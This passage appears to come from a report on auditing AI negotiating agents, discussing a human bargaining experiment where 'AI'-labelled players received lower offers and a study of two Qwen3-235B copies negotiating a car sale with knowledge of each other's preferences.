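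In groups with both labels, players labelled "AI" earned an average of £0.73 per round, about 18% less than the £0.88 earned by players labelled "Human". In their first proposals, "Human" players who faced one opponent with each label offered 3.3 points to the "Human" opponent and 2.4 to the "AI" opponent. The gap was about the same whether the instructions described the AI as acting for itself or on behalf of a person.

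The players labelled "AI" were people who didn't know about the label, so their behavior should have been the same on average at the start. It could have diverged later if players who kept getting low offers became more aggressive or gave in sooner. In an audit of a model, scripting the counterpart's messages prevents this.

Godazgar and her co-authors checked memory and belief separately. After the last round, participants had to name their opponents' labels, and the researchers excluded the 84 who got them wrong. The researchers later asked whether participants had doubted that the opponents shown as AI really were AI, and 9.2% said they had. Among those who had seen an "AI" label, the share may have been as high as 12%, because 543 participants had only "Human" opponents. The question also came after all the bargaining and may itself have raised doubts.

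It is hard to find a bargaining experiment that checks whether a model, rather than a person, believed a label saying its opponent was human or AI. Without that check, a finding that a model treats "human" and "AI" opponents alike is as ambiguous as Vohra and Ravikiran's null result for names.

Even an accurate belief about the counterpart may not affect a negotiation in the expected way. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as price, colour and warranty. In some conditions, one or both copies received a ranked list of what the other side wanted. The copies' written reasoning showed that they understood and used this information. The table shows each side's score, from 0 (its walk-away point) to 1 (its ideal deal).

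| Who knew the other side's preferences | Buyer | Seller | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer did better. The seller tended to give the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return. The seller's loss of 0.044 is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that it gained. The beliefs in this experiment concerned preferences, but the same could happen with beliefs about AI status. An agent that correctly perceives the buyer as a weak model might explain the terms more carefully instead of exploiting it.

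The final price depended much more on the first price either side proposed than on how much either side cared about price. So if the selling agent opens with a different offer when it believes the buyer is an AI, that difference may last through the whole negotiation, even if the agent never uses the belief again. The auditor should record opening offers as well as final discounts, and ask about the buyer's AI status in a copy made just before the first offer.
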